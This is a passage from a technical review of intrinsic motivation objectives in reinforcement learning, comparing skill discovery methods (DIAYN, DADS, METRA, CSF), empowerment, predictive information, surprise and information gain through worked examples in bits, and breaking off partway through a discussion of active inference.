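These choices can change which skills count as different. Suppose one skill moves an agent clockwise around a circular track and another moves it anticlockwise. Over many laps, both visit every cell equally often, so a single state doesn't show which skill is running, and DIAYN's quantity is 0 bits. If every run lasts one lap, both skills end where they began, so VIC's quantity is also 0 bits. But any single step shows the direction, so DADS's quantity is 1 bit.

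Suppose instead that two skills have taken the agent to different rooms, where it now stands still. The room identifies the skill, so DIAYN's quantity, $I(Z;S)$, is 1 bit. The next state is the same as the current one and adds no information about the skill, so DADS's quantity, $I(Z;S'\mid S)$, is 0. The information in a pair of states is the sum of the two, $I(Z;S,S')=I(Z;S)+I(Z;S'\mid S)$, and is 1 bit in both examples.

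*Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* (Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2026) treats skill objectives as variants of empowerment with different outcome variables, and matches each to a different kind of goal-reaching. This supports the idea of a family of objectives with adjustable settings, although the designer has to choose the outcome variable.

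### Why a skill reward can discourage exploration

Suppose the robot with four skills enters a room it has never seen. The classifier has not been trained on data from the room and may give the skill in use a probability of only 1 per cent. The reward is then $\log_2 0.01+2=-4.64$ bits, compared with 2 bits for going somewhere familiar. The robot learns to avoid the room, even though the room might have been a good destination for one of its skills.

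Gregor and colleagues had this problem with the first version of VIC, which found distinct options in familiar regions but failed to explore new ones. *Intrinsically motivated option learning* argues that this is to be expected, because empowerment concerns influence that the agent can recognise, and the agent cannot yet recognise its influence in a place it has just discovered. A reward for surprise or for learning would instead send the robot into the room.

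This is partly a training problem, since a robot that reached the new room often enough for the classifier to learn about it might eventually earn more reward. But the reward also has an upper limit that better training does not raise. Four skills can never earn more than 2 bits on average, so once the classifier can tell them apart, the robot gains no more reward by going further. Skills that take it to four neighbouring cells score as well as skills that take it to the four corners of the building.

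### Skills that differ only in trivial details

A large repertoire forces a robot in a small grid to spread out, because 30 distinguishable skills need about 30 places, but it may not have this effect on a robot with many joints. A humanoid robot can hold its elbow at 30 slightly different angles without taking a step, and if its sensors are precise, each angle identifies a skill perfectly. Park and colleagues report that skill learners often end up with such simple, static behaviours. They attribute this to KL divergence, which depends on how well one can tell two distributions apart, not on how far apart their states are. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) describes the same problem with minor differences between skills.

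Eysenbach and colleagues recognised in 2018 that distinguishable skills need not be diverse in any meaningful sense. Their remedy was to reward random actions within each skill, so DIAYN's full objective is

$$I(S;Z)+H(A\mid S,Z).$$

A skill that must act as randomly as possible while remaining recognisable has to stay well away from the states that other skills use. For grid worlds, Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the only optimum divides the cells evenly among the skills, with each skill visiting the cells in its share equally often. Simulated bodies trained with DIAYN learned to run forwards and backwards, hop and do flips without any external reward. A four-legged robot learned to jump and to walk along many curves, though never in a straight line.

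The designer can also restrict what counts as an outcome, much as the choice of sensors restricts empowerment. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, warn that an agent can gain a lot of control over meaningless variables. In Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, they therefore count only the agent's inventory as an outcome. Otherwise, a skill that lowered the agent's health to a recognisable level would have been rewarded like any other. This works, but it relies on the designer's opinion of what matters.

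### METRA and the argument over distance

METRA builds distance into the objective. It replaces the KL divergence between the joint distribution $p(s,z)$ and the product $p(s)p(z)$ with the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. Park and colleagues measure the distance between states by the fewest steps needed to get from one to the other. Thirty elbow angles are then close together because the robot can switch between them quickly, while the far end of the building is distant even if it looks similar on camera.

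In practice, METRA learns a map $\phi$ from states to points in a space with only a few dimensions, and treats each skill $z$ as a direction in that space. The reward for a step from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$r=(\phi(s')-\phi(s))\cdot z,\qquad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\phi(s')-\phi(s)\rVert\le 1\ \text{ for neighbouring states.}$$

The limit prevents the map from inflating distances, so two states ten steps apart can be at most ten units apart on it. In a corridor with two skills, $z=+1$ and $z=-1$, the map could be the robot's position. A skill that goes one cell in its own direction earns a total reward of 1, and one that goes ten cells earns 10. The mutual information between the skill and the final cell is 1 bit in both cases.

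Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods on five simulated robots and tasks. Only METRA learned to move around in varied directions when a four-legged robot or a humanoid had to work from 64×64-pixel camera images. The floors were coloured so that the robot could work out its location from the images. DIAYN and DADS covered little ground even on an easier four-legged robot that received its position and joint angles directly. Park and colleagues note that METRA's map assumes a journey takes as long in one direction as in the other, and that the simplified reward considers only behaviours that travel in a straight line on the map.

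Zheng and colleagues accept that METRA works well but dispute the reason. They first point out that METRA, as programmed, limits the length of a step only on average and not for every pair of neighbouring states. After 20 million steps of training on the four-legged robot, the average squared length was 0.9884, almost exactly the limit of 1, but individual steps varied around it. With the looser limit, they show, the training objective for the map approximates a known lower bound on mutual information. Writing $\Delta\phi$ for $\phi(s')-\phi(s)$, and measuring in natural units, the bound is

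$$I(S,S';Z)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta\phi\cdot z\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\mathbb{E}_{z'}\,e^{\Delta\phi\cdot z'}\right].$$

Methods that use this bound are called contrastive because the bound rises when $\Delta\phi$ aligns with the skill that produced it and falls when $\Delta\phi$ aligns with random skills $z'$. CSF trains its map directly on the bound, without using a Wasserstein distance.

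The policy is a different matter. Both METRA and CSF reward the policy with the first term alone. In the corridor, let each skill shift the map by $d$ in its own direction at every step. The full bound is then worth 0.82 bits when $d=1$ and just under 1 bit when $d=3$, and it can never exceed 1 bit however large $d$ becomes. The first term triples. The full bound gives almost no incentive to take longer strides once an observer can tell the skills apart, but the first term always does. Zheng and colleagues call the missing second term "anti-exploration", and prove that the reward without it is a lower bound on a difference between two mutual informations,

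$$I(S,S';Z)-I(S,S';\phi(S')-\phi(S)).$$

Zheng and colleagues' experiments support part of each side's case. METRA's coverage did not change when they replaced its training objective for the map with the contrastive bound. CSF performed about as well as METRA across six tasks, although METRA was slightly better at sending the humanoid to chosen goals. But when they put the second term back, so that CSF's policy maximised ordinary mutual information, CSF failed to discover skills. Its performance also collapsed when they replaced the product $\Delta\phi\cdot z$ with other measures of how well a transition matches a skill.

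The experiments make it hard to credit METRA's success to the Wasserstein distance itself. They also support Park and colleagues' original criticism of plain mutual information, which did badly. The rewards in METRA and CSF are now far from plain mutual information. Two skills that walk round the circular track in opposite directions have 1 bit of $I(Z;S,S')$, but their total reward from METRA or CSF over a full lap is zero because $\phi$ returns to its starting value. These methods reward sustained movement in different directions, which happens to be very useful for learning to walk.

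Later papers still differ on whether methods that maximise distance count as mutual-information methods. *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (2025) and *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) separate the two classes, while *Scaling Empowered Agents* lists METRA with the mutual-information methods. The source of a method's exploration matters more than its label for deciding whether a single drive explains intrinsic motivation. In DIAYN, exploration comes partly from a bonus for random actions, and in CSF it depends on subtracting a second mutual information. Both objectives fit the common notation, but neither gets its exploration from $I(S;Z)$ or $I(S,S';Z)$ alone.

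### Having control and exerting it

Skill learners and empowerment maximisers are easy to confuse because both use mutual information between behaviour and outcome. Capdepuy (2010) separated potential from actual information flow in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) turns this distinction into two definitions.

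Both definitions concern the agent's state at a random future moment, $S_+$. Imagine that a run stops with probability $1-\gamma$ at each moment, and that $S_+$ is the state the agent is in when it stops. The distribution of $S_+$ under a given skill is the skill's state occupancy,

$$p(s_+=s\mid s_0,z)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,p(s_t=s\mid s_0,z).$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, the starting moment has a weight of 10 per cent, the next 9 per cent, the one after that 8.1 per cent, and so on. *Effective empowerment* is the mutual information that a particular set of skills achieves from a starting state $s_0$, and *potential empowerment* is the most that any set of skills could achieve from there:

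$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}(\pi,s_0)=I^{\pi}(Z;S_+\mid s_0),\qquad \mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s_0)=\max_{\pi,\,p(z)}I^{\pi}(Z;S_+\mid s_0).$$

Potential empowerment uses the same idea as Klyubin and colleagues' original measure, but replaces fixed action sequences with skills that can react to events, and the fixed horizon with a random stopping time. It is a property of the state. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) applies a similar capacity to a person, also to score the person's situation rather than to forecast behaviour.

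Ji and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hiker on a mountain that is easier to descend than to climb. A hiker who maximises potential empowerment climbs to the peak, where many trails begin, and stays there. A hiker who maximises effective empowerment walks down whichever trail the code $z$ selects, so anyone who later met the hiker could tell which trail it was.

Suppose eight trails lead from the peak to eight different villages, and only the hiker's final position counts. The peak has 3 bits of potential empowerment. A hiker who stays there regardless of the code achieves 0 bits of effective empowerment, because the final position doesn't depend on the code. A hiker who follows the code achieves all 3 bits but ends up in a village, with a steep climb back to the other trails.

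The skill reward fits in below both quantities. As *Scaling Empowered Agents* explains, the average reward from a classifier is at most the effective empowerment of the skills, which is at most the potential empowerment of the state:

$$\text{average skill reward}\;\le\;\mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}(\pi,s_0)\;\le\;\mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s_0).$$

The first gap comes from the classifier's mistakes and the second from suboptimal skills. The chain holds only if the classifier predicts the skill from the starting state and $S_+$. With other outcome variables, such as the single transitions in DADS, the reward bounds a different mutual information.

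### Potential empowerment as a radius

Ji and colleagues also give potential empowerment a geometric meaning. Let $\mathcal{P}(s_0)$ be the set of all state occupancies that the agent could produce from $s_0$ by following one policy or another. They prove that

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s_0)=\min_{q}\;\max_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s_0)}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q).$$

One can read $q$ as a forecast of where the agent will be, made without knowing which policy it will follow. The inner maximum is the forecast's error for the policy it fits worst, and the outer minimum chooses the forecast that minimizes this worst-case error. Potential empowerment is therefore the radius, measured in KL divergence, of the smallest ball containing the distributions over future states that the agent's policies can produce. If all policies produced the same distribution, one forecast would fit them all and the radius would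 be zero.

The smallest useful example has two outcomes. A robot must go through one of two doors, into room A or room B, and only the room it ends up in counts. By choosing at random with different odds it can produce any distribution over the two rooms. A forecast of 50–50 is 1 bit away from a robot that always chooses A, and 1 bit away from one that always chooses B. A forecast of 90–10 in favour of A does better against the first robot but is 3.32 bits away from the second. The best forecast is 50–50, so the radius is 1 bit, which is also the capacity of a reliable choice between two results. (Under the full definition, the starting moment counts too and reveals nothing about the choice. If the robot goes through a door at its first step and then stays in the room, the figure is $\gamma$ bits, or 0.9 when $\gamma=0.9$.)

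Now suppose that the door to A jams half the time, leaving the robot in B. The robot can then reach A with any probability from 0 to 1/2. The best forecast gives A a probability of 1/5, which is 0.32 bits away from both extremes, "always go to B" and "always try A". By the theorem, every skill in an optimal repertoire is equally far from the centre, which is the average of the skills' occupancies. The robot should therefore try A two-fifths of the time, so that it reaches A with an average probability of 1/5.

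Ji and colleagues use essentially the same example as the jammed door to criticise the common choice of a uniform $p(z)$. A robot with two skills that it uses equally often can achieve only 0.31 bits here, so a uniform distribution over a short list of skills, as in DIAYN, can fall short of capacity. A uniform distribution over a continuous range of codes avoids this shortfall, because the policy can devote 60 per cent of the range to one behaviour and 40 per cent to the other. METRA and CSF already use continuous codes for many of their tasks.

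The equality between capacity and radius is a standard result in information theory, and Ji and colleagues' contribution is applying it to state occupancies. They take it to show that states with high empowerment are central, although the centre in the theorem is a forecast of future states rather than a place. In one of their grids, the agent could pick up a key that opened extra areas. The policy that maximised potential empowerment fetched the key before going to the middle of the map. An agent in the same cell without the key would have been just as central physically but had a smaller radius.

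### Why doorways can score highly

A second result of theirs rewrites potential empowerment in terms of time. Suppose the agent makes repeated attempts to reach some future state $s_+$, and each attempt starts from $s_0$ and stops at random as before. Let $H(s_+)$ be the number of attempts it needs if it draws a new skill each time, and $H(s_+\mid z)$ the number if it sticks to skill $z$. Then

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s_0)=\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\log_2\mathbb{E}[H(s_+)]-\log_2\mathbb{E}[H(s_+\mid z)]\Big].$$

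If four skills lead to four different rooms, an agent that picks skills at random needs four attempts on average to reach a given room, while an agent that picks the right skill needs one. On a log scale, the difference is $\log_2 4-\log_2 1=2$ bits. If two of the four skills lead to the same room, an agent picking at random needs only two attempts on average to reach it. The difference for those two skills is then 1 bit, and the average over all four is 1.5 bits, as before. The two calculations agree exactly because the expected number of attempts is one divided by the probability of success.

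Ji and colleagues present this as the reason that bottlenecks, such as a doorway between two rooms, have high empowerment. At a doorway, an agent that commits to going left or right saves a lot of time compared with one that keeps switching between them. But the formula holds in every state, so it does not by itself show that doorways have the highest empowerment. The evidence for that comes from two small grids, each split in half with one narrow opening between the halves. With $\gamma=0.5$, which looks ahead one step on average, the opening scored highest when it was in the middle, but the centres of the two halves scored highest when it was in the corner. With $\gamma=0.95$, which looks ahead 19 steps on average, the opening scored highest in both grids. A doorway therefore has the highest empowerment only if the horizon is long enough for the agent to make use of both sides.

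### What each agent is free to change

Both objectives use the same measure of how good a set of skills is from a given starting state $s_0$, and the best possible set has an effective empowerment equal to the potential empowerment of $s_0$. A skill learner usually takes its starting state as given and improves its skills from there. An empowerment maximiser instead chooses which states to be in, scoring each one as if it had the best possible skills there. Its reward at each step is the potential empowerment of its current state, and it seeks the policy that maximises the expected discounted sum of these rewards.

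A robot can do well on one objective and badly on the other. Suppose it stands among four pits and has four skills that each jump into a different pit. The skills are perfectly distinguishable, so they earn the full 2 bits for where they end. The robot can do nothing more once it is in a pit, so its potential empowerment there is 0, but the skill reward doesn't penalise this loss of options. An empowerment maximiser would stay out of the pits to keep its options, but potential empowerment doesn't reward using them. If the robot simply stood still whatever the code, its effective empowerment would also be 0.

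A skill learner can still help an empowerment maximiser, since the skills it learns from a state provide a lower estimate of that state's potential empowerment. Gregor and colleagues suggested this use in 2016, arguing that an agent should head for states where it expects to have the most control after learning, because an option it never learns to carry out is of no use to it. Such an agent needs one policy for reaching good states and another for testing what it can do from them. SEE, the algorithm in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, works this way. The second policy has to practise in many different starting states, because skills learned in one state can reveal very little about what the agent could do from another.

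## Predictive information, prediction error and information gain

Empowerment and skill rewards give an agent little reason to look into a room it has never seen. Curiosity rewards could fill this gap. Researchers have proposed three main formulas for curiosity, based on predictive information (how well the past predicts the future), prediction error (how wrong the agent's predictions are), and information gain (how much the agent learns). Each formula would lead an agent to different rooms in the same building.

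### How much the past reveals about the future

In 1999 Bialek and Tishby, in *Predictive Information*, defined a measure of how much the past of a data stream reveals about its future. Let $H(T)$ be the entropy of $T$ successive observations. If the statistics of the stream stay the same over time, the last $T$ observations and the next $T$ each have entropy $H(T)$, and together they have entropy $H(2T)$. The *predictive information* is the mutual information between them:

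$$I_{\text{pred}}(T)=2H(T)-H(2T).$$

If a screen shows one of four images, picked at random at every step, then $H(T)=2T$ bits and the predictive information is $4T-4T=0$. If a clock instead shows the same four images in a fixed cycle, seeing one image reveals all the rest. $H(T)$ is then 2 bits however long the observer watches, and the predictive information is $4-2=2$ bits. Those 2 bits specify the clock's phase, meaning which image it has reached.

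If the observer doesn't know the rules behind the stream, early observations also help to predict later ones by revealing those rules. For a model with $K$ unknown parameters, Bialek and Tishby find that the predictive information after $N$ observations is about $\tfrac{K}{2}\log_2 N$ bits, which equals the information the data provide about the model. For example, if the four images on the screen appear with fixed but unknown frequencies, the model has three unknown parameters, since the fourth frequency follows from the others. The predictive information then rises by about 1.5 bits each time the number of observations doubles. In *Predictability, complexity and learning*, Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby therefore treat this growth rate as a count of the model's dimensions.

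Bialek and Tishby wanted to measure the complexity of a signal, and their observer only watches. A robot can change what it observes. Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018), in *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*, credit Nihat Ay and colleagues with making predictive information a motive for robots in 2008. The robots generally use a one-step version, in which $S$ is the current sensor reading and $S'$ the next one:

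$$I(S;S')=H(S')-H(S'\mid S).$$

The first term is large when the readings vary, and the second is small when each reading is predictable from the one before. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) notes that the result is zero under both complete order and complete randomness. A robot therefore scores zero if it sits still or if its readings are pure noise.

### Robots that keep changing what they do

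Zahedi, Ay and Der (2009) tried maximising predictive information in chains of connected robots. Each robot had its own controller and could not communicate with the others, yet the chain's movement was more coordinated when the controllers maximised it for each wheel separately.

Martius, Der and Ay (2013), in *Information driven self-organization of complex robotic behaviors*, extended the method to simulated robots with many joints. A robot that keeps developing new behaviour has no stable long-run statistics from which to compute predictive information, so they computed it over a short moving window, conditioned on the robot's state at the start of the window. They called the result time-local predictive information.

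For one joint and the shortest window, the formula reduces to $\tfrac12\log_2(1+L^2)$ bits, where $L$ is how much a small change in one reading changes the next. The score is 0 at $L=0$, 0.5 bits at $L=1$ and 1.66 bits at $L=3$. A controller can therefore raise its score by making the joint more sensitive to small disturbances. This makes the joint's position less and less stable until the joint jumps to another position, where the process starts again, so the robot keeps changing its behaviour even though nothing in its controller is random.

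One of the robots, ARMBAND, was a ring of segments with 18 motorised joints. It was too weak to hold itself in a circle, so it couldn't simply roll. Each joint had its own controller, a single artificial neuron. The ring hardly moved when the controllers were fixed. When they adjusted themselves fast enough, it began to roll, climbed over obstacles, and reversed when it hit a wall. It stopped when Martius and colleagues switched the adjustment off, and started again when they switched it back on.

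The other was a humanoid with 17 joints that sensed only its own joint angles. Martius and colleagues ran it for 40 minutes each on flat ground, hanging from a bungee-like spring, attached to a high bar and in a narrow pit. The controller's parameters formed a distinct group for each setting. Over a few seconds the robot's movements were fairly simple, with many joints moving together, but the pattern soon changed. Over longer periods the robot covered a much wider range of movement than with the adjustment switched off.

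These experiments show that a robot can produce varied, coordinated movement without a task, but they are weaker evidence that predictive information is the reason. Apart from its step size, the rule that adjusted ARMBAND's joints is the same as one Der had earlier derived from a different principle, homeokinesis, so the rolling is not evidence for one principle over the other. The formula also relies on approximations, including the assumption that noise is small and Gaussian. *Information Anatomy of Stochastic Equilibria* (2014) objects that the robots did not maximise the conditional mutual information in the definition, because the formula depends on readings from the middle of the window, which the definition averages out. Martius and colleagues had allowed for something like this by suggesting that the formula could be treated as a new objective.

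### Surprise and learning

The second formula for curiosity is prediction error. *A unified strategy for implementing curiosity and empowerment driven reinforcement learning* (Magrans de Abril and Kanai, 2018) traces it to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 1991 proposed an agent that measures the distance between the state it predicted and the state it observed. In 2017 Deepak Pathak and colleagues adapted the idea to camera images. They added a network that removes whatever is irrelevant to predicting the effects of the agent's actions, so the agent measures its error only on the rest.

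The nearest equivalent of prediction error in bits is *surprise*, $-\log_2 p(s'\mid s,a)$, where $p$ is the probability the agent assigned to the observation $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. An event that the agent assigned a probability of 1/4 has a surprise of 2 bits. If the agent's probabilities are accurate given what it knows, its average surprise is the conditional entropy $H(S'\mid S,A)$.

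*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) uses surprise to define an agent that needs no teacher and whose only goal is to explore its world completely. This works in a deterministic world, where only something the agent didn't know can surprise it. But random events are also surprising, and *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) points out that noise distracts such an agent from finding out which world it is in.

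The third formula, *information gain*, rewards the agent for changing its beliefs. Let $\Theta$ stand for the facts about how the world works that the agent does not yet know. The agent has a probability for each possible value $\theta$, and updates these probabilities after every observation. Its expected information gain is the average KL divergence from its old beliefs to its new ones:

$$I(\Theta;S'\mid S,A)=\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\theta\mid s,a,s')\,\|\,p(\theta\mid s,a)\big)\right].$$

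Biehl and colleagues credit this reward to Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1995) and to a later version of Orseau's agent, which appears in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013). Exact updating is infeasible for most large models, so VIME (Houthooft et al., 2016) approximates the gain with a neural network that represents its own uncertainty.

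Average surprise and information gain differ by exactly the amount of noise:

$$H(S'\mid S,A)=I(\Theta;S'\mid S,A)+H(S'\mid S,A,\Theta).$$

The last term is the uncertainty that would remain even if the agent knew exactly how the world works. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, by Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, makes the same distinction between uncertainty in the agent's beliefs and noise in the environment. Orseau and colleagues prove that their agent does not treat noise as information, and that it learns to predict even the results of actions it never takes.

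They also prove that Orseau's agent avoids traps it could not escape, because it could learn nothing more there. An agent that maximises empowerment would avoid the same traps because it could do nothing there. Unlike empowerment, information gain runs out, because over its lifetime an agent can expect to gain at most its initial uncertainty, $H(\Theta)$ bits.

### Four rooms with four images

The differences are easiest to see in a building where every room shows the same four images. The robot has four buttons.

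- The *screen* shows a random image at every step, whichever button the robot presses.
- The *clock* goes through the images in a fixed order, and the buttons have no effect on it.
- The *switchboard* has one button for each image, and the robot knows which is which.
- The *sealed box* always contains the same image. The robot sees it on entering but has no idea beforehand which image it will be, and no button changes it.

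The robot is already familiar with the first three rooms and has an image in view in each, so its scores there are the same at every step. For the room with the sealed box, which it has never entered, the first score is for the step through the door and the second is for any later step. All scores are in bits and are calculated one step ahead, with the image as the only observation.

| Room | Predictive information | Prediction error (surprise) | Information gain | Empowerment |
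|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Clock | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switchboard | 0 to 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Sealed box, before learning | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Sealed box, after learning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each column ranks the rooms differently. Before the robot has seen inside the box, only the box room has any information gain, but the box and screen rooms have equal prediction error. Afterwards, only the screen room has any prediction error, and no room has any information gain. Empowerment is highest in the switchboard room throughout.

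A robot that seeks surprise would therefore watch the random screen forever, a failure often called the noisy-TV problem. Pathak and colleagues' filter helps because the buttons don't affect the screen, so the filter can discard the images that cause the surprise. But the buttons don't affect what is in the sealed box either, so the same filter could remove a reason to look inside. A screen that changed at random only when the robot pressed a button would be harder to deal with, because a change of image would then be evidence that the robot had pressed one.

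Empowerment gives no reward for watching the screen either, but for a different reason. The images vary a great deal, but the agent does not control them. In *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023) stress that empowerment counts only the variety an agent can deliberately bring about.

The switchboard's predictive information depends on how the robot presses the buttons. If the robot presses them in a fixed order, the images follow one another as they do on the clock, and the score is 2 bits. If it presses them at random, no image helps predict the next, and the score is 0. The score is also 0 if it keeps pressing the same button, because the image never varies. The robot's empowerment is 2 bits in all three cases, since it could produce any of the images at any time.

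The sealed box's predictive information depends on when one starts counting. The robot's view from the doorway is the same whatever the box contains, so it gives no information about the image inside. The first look inside predicts every later look perfectly. Bialek and Tishby's formula covers the whole stream of images and gives the box 2 bits, the same as the clock, for an observer who has not yet seen inside. The formula does not distinguish learning a permanent fact from learning the phase of a cycle.

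Biehl and colleagues define predictive information for an agent that compares plans, so they fix the planned actions and take into account everything the agent has already observed. Under this definition, the clock and the switchboard both score 0 because the robot already knows every image that will follow. The sealed box scores 2 bits before the robot enters. Predictive information can favour either the clock or the sealed box, depending on which definition a designer uses.

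### One identity with three terms

Three of these quantities nevertheless add up to a single mutual information. The chain rule for mutual information splits what several variables jointly reveal into what the first one reveals, what the second adds, and so on. Applied to the current observation $S$, the action $A$ and the unknown facts $\Theta$, it gives

$$I(S,A,\Theta;S')=I(S;S')+I(A;S'\mid S)+I(\Theta;S'\mid S,A).$$

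To check this, write each term on the right as a difference of entropies:

$$\big[H(S')-H(S'\mid S)\big]+\big[H(S'\mid S)-H(S'\mid S,A)\big]+\big[H(S'\mid S,A)-H(S'\mid S,A,\Theta)\big].$$

The entropies in the middle cancel and leave $H(S')-H(S'\mid S,A,\Theta)$, which is the left-hand side.

The first term is one-step predictive information. The second is effective empowerment over one step, with single actions in place of skills, averaged over the states the robot visits. It can be lower than the potential empowerment in the table. The third term is information gain. Prediction error is not a term because average surprise also includes noise, which the identity leaves out.

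In each room, the next image has 2 bits of entropy if the robot uses the switchboard's buttons equally often and has not yet seen inside the box. On the screen, all 2 bits are noise and the sum is 0. On the clock they are predictive information, and in the sealed box they are information gain. On the switchboard, the policy determines how they divide:

| How the robot presses the buttons | $I(S;S')$ | $I(A;S'\mid S)$ | Sum |
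|---|---|---|---|
| Any button at random | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| All four in a fixed order | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| In that order, but skipping one button half the time | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Two buttons in alternation | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first three policies all achieve the maximum, so maximising the sum does not favour any one of them over the others. A term can also fall while the sum rises. If the robot switches from alternating between two buttons to pressing all four at random, the sum rises from 1 bit to 2, but predictive information falls from 1 bit to 0.

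Learning has a similar effect. Suppose the robot does not yet know how the switchboard is wired, and every way of matching the buttons to the images is equally likely. If it presses a button at random, its choice gives no information about which image will appear, so effective empowerment is 0. The image that appears shows how that button is wired, so the information gain is 2 bits. Once the robot knows the wiring, effective empowerment is 2 bits and information gain is 0. The sum is 2 bits throughout, so a reward equal to the sum does not increase as the robot learns.

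The same reward would also make a robot explore poorly. Over ten steps, the clock yields 20 bits, while the sealed box yields 2 bits on entry and then nothing. A robot that had to choose one room for those ten steps would watch a clock it already understood. A designer could send it into the box by putting a large weight on the third term, but then the weight would explain the robot's choice.

The names of the terms also depend on the order in which the chain rule takes the variables. If the action comes first, the identity begins

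$$I(A;S')+I(S;S'\mid A)+\dots$$

If a robot presses the switchboard's buttons in a fixed sequence, reordering the terms attributes all 2 bits to the action, and the current image adds nothing. In the original order, all 2 bits counted as predictive information, even though the robot and the room are the same. Six orders are possible, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer the one whose terms match the names researchers already use.

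The identity therefore supports only a common notation, which is the weakest kind of unification. Biehl and colleagues offer a broader common notation. In their framework, an agent first predicts the consequences of each plan, and those predictions can then be scored by any of several intrinsic rewards, including empowerment, predictive information and information gain. The designer still has to choose the reward, and an agent with the same beliefs would choose a different room under each one.

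Magrans de Abril and Kanai instead treat curiosity and empowerment as flows of information in opposite directions. Empowerment is the flow from the agent's action to the next state, $I(A;S'\mid S)$. Curiosity is the flow from the next state to the action $A'$ that the agent takes in response, $I(S';A'\mid S,A)$. This second quantity measures responsiveness rather than learning. A robot that pressed a different button for each image on the random screen would score the full 2 bits at every step and never learn anything. Their test world was a deterministic set of three rooms, so it contained nothing like the screen.

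Their practical proposal doesn't depend on this symmetry. Computing empowerment requires a model that predicts the results of actions, and a curious agent learns such a model as it explores. They therefore suggest training the model with a curiosity reward and then using it to compute empowerment, which serves as a separate reward.

### Curiosity about one's own influence

Becker-Ehmck and colleagues connected the two more closely in *Exploration via Empowerment Gain* (2021), where they reward an agent for improving its estimate of its own empowerment. The agent then explores to find out what it can control. They argue that this reward combines three older motives for exploration: novelty, surprise and learning progress.

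The switchboard with unknown wiring shows how this differs from information gain. The first button the robot tries gives it 2 bits of information about the wiring, the second $\log_2 3=1.58$ bits and the third 1 bit. The fourth gives none, because only one image is left. The robot's one-step empowerment starts at 0. After the first press, it can choose between the image it knows how to produce and some other image, so its empowerment is 1 bit. This rises to 1.58 bits after the second press and 2 bits after the third. If the reward is the rise in estimated empowerment, the robot receives 1, 0.58 and 0.42 bits for the three presses, a total of 2 bits, compared with 4.58 bits of information gain.

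An ordinary empowerment maximiser would have no reason to stay in the room, because its empowerment there is 0 when it arrives. An agent rewarded for empowerment gain has a reason to try the buttons, and the reward stops when it has mastered them.

In simple grid experiments, Becker-Ehmck and colleagues found that the agent was still interested in the whole grid but concentrated on areas where it perceived more influence. It avoided very random areas and traps that would limit its control. Rewarding empowerment gain therefore removes the attraction of the random screen without a separate filter. It also makes the agent's curiosity narrower than the kind Berlyne studied, in which people wanted to know who had written a quotation although the answer gave them no new power over anything. The image in the sealed box is like the author's name, because once the robot knows that the buttons do nothing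 there, finding out which image the box contains cannot improve its estimate of what it can control. Empowerment gain therefore gives it no reason to look.

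## Attempts to derive every drive from one objective

The chain rule puts predictive information, influence and learning into one equation, but it doesn't explain why an agent would pursue any of them. Several researchers have tried to derive curiosity, skill learning or empowerment from a single principle for how an agent should act. In each case the designer must also supply something else, such as the agent's preferences or a choice of hidden variables. The unification is weaker when more of the resulting behaviour comes from these additions.

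### Active inference

The most ambitious of these principles comes from neuroscience. Active inference, a theory that Karl Friston and colleagues developed, explains both perception and action as ways of reducing surprise. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, describes its reasoning, which has roughly four steps:

1. A living thing can survive only in a limited range of conditions, so it makes some observations much more often than others. A person's body temperature, for example, is nearly always close to 37 °C.
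2. The distribution of these usual observations, $P(o)$, serves as the agent's preferences. An observation that is unlikely under $P$ has a high surprise, $-\log_2 P(o)$.
3. The agent usually cannot compute this surprise, because many hidden states of the world could have caused the same observation. It can compute an upper bound, called variational free energy, and it improves its beliefs by lowering that bound.
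4. The agent also chooses the plan that it expects to have the lowest free energy in the future.

If the agent's beliefs are accurate, the expected free energy of a plan is

$$G=\mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 P(o)\right]-I(S;O),$$

where $S$ is the hidden state and $O$ is the observation that the plan leads to. The first term is low when the plan leads to preferred observations. The second is the information the agent expects to gain about the hidden state, so the formula contains both a preference and a form of curiosity.

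In the building where every room shows the same four images, the first term is 2 bits in every room if the robot likes all four equally. The hidden state here is any lasting fact that the robot doesn't yet know. Looking into the sealed box would reveal 2 bits about it, so $G$ is 0 there and 2 in front of the random screen, the clock and the switchboard. The robot looks into the box, after which $G$ is 2 everywhere and the robot has no reason to choose the switchboard, the only room where its buttons do anything. It would go there if it preferred one image to the others, but then the preference would explain its choice.

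### Separating beliefs from motives

The fourth step is the hardest to justify. Biehl and colleagues point out that some papers on active inference describe expected free energy as following from variational free energy, which suggests that an agent with this kind of perception could have no other motive. To find out whether this is so, they separated the theory into three operations:

1. *Inference.* For every sequence of future actions, the agent works out how likely each future observation is, along with each state of the environment and each possible set of rules governing it.
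2. *Evaluation.* A motivation function turns these probabilities into a score for the sequence.
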